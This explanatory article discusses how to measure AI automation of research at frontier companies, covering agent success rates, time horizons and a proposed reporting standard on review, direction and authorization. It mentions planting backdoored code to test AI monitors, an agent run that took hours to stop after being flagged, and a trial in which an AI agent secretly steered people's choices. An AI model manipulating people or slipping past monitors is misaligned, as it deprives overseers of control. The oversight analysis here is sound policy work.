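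OpenAI reported in November that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. Averaging these results into an index would hide what still holds research back.

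The 46% also suggests that the 50% time horizon on OpenAI's own tasks is about three hours, less than a tenth of the roughly one work week that METR had just estimated for the leading models. Some of the difference comes from how successes are counted, because a researcher may step in to save time when the agent would have succeeded eventually. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate and may hand over harder ones as agents improve, so the success rate could stay flat despite real progress.

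OpenAI still uses common scales. Its November post includes an "OpenAI ECI" among its measures of output, alongside lines of code and numbers of experiments. In June, METR also used benchmark scores from OpenAI when it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was below the Critical threshold.

### Measuring what companies hand over

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argues that measures of quantity are already saturated or soon will be. OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in August and 5.7 in November, but nobody knows how much research an agent workday produces. In 88 hours, about 10,000 agents on one mathematics project generated 130 billion tokens, which would take one person thousands of years to read.

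Pistillo and colleagues would instead track which functions a company has delegated to AI. They want a US government task force to develop a reporting standard, with independent checks on what companies report. Their proposed measures fall into three groups.

**Review.** A company would plant flaws in its agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and report how many got past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. US airport security tests its staff similarly, by projecting fake images of weapons onto X-ray screens. The company would also report how long people take to deal with a problem. In one OpenAI incident, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours.

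**Direction.** Companies would publish automation levels for each category of task and flag any line of research in which AI leads every step. Anthropic's overall share of AI-led tasks can't show whether such lines exist. A share of 25% could mean that AI leads a quarter of the tasks in every project, with people involved in all of them, or that it leads every task in a quarter of the projects, which might already be improving models with little human direction. Companies would also report how much computing power agents can spend on experiments without asking anyone.

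**Authorization.** Companies would list the decisions they reserve for people, such as starting a large training run, and disclose any case in which an AI agent made one. Companies would also plant flawed proposals and count how many the responsible staff rejected, to check that people don't just approve whatever AI suggests. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, 86% of participants' choices matched the option their AI agent had been secretly told to favor.

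The measures of review and authorization mainly indicate whether people could catch a dangerous system, and a company with a fairly weak model could still score badly on them. A cautious company could also have people make every decision even if its models were able to. How much a company delegates is therefore an imperfect measure of its models' capability, although competition gives companies a reason to delegate whatever their models can do.

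### Which measures move first

Faster research affects a capability index only after it has improved a finished model, and it may take several more models before a change in slope is clear. The level of automation, how often agents succeed without intervention, and how much computing power they control can all change before then. Claude's share of AI-led work reached 26% in August, about three months before Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet its threshold. But nobody had said in advance what share would matter, so the figure could serve only as a warning.

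Such a warning still matters, because Anthropic's clause about pace also counts progress the company expects. The flag for research that AI leads from start to finish is probably the most useful early sign, especially if agents also control the computing power for it. It would show that people were no longer slowing down that line of research. Showing that overall progress had doubled would still require a measure of results, such as an index. METR's May review recommended tracking algorithmic efficiency, which companies can estimate in smaller training runs without waiting for their next leading model.

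Lines of code, agent workdays and the share of code written by AI are much less likely to show early that a threshold has been crossed. Like an index, they saturate, lump together work of very different value, and need an uncertain conversion before they can be compared with a threshold. Staff surveys can be quicker, because employees notice a change before it shows up in benchmarks, but only if companies ask for precise probabilities and specify what kind of uplift they mean.

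Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has set a value for its published automation measures that would oblige it to act. They propose that independent auditors pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If those people couldn't, development that depended on the research would stop. This avoids the conversion problem, but it tests the staff's understanding instead of the AI's ability. A company whose researchers understood everything their agents did would pass every audit, even if those agents had doubled the pace of progress.
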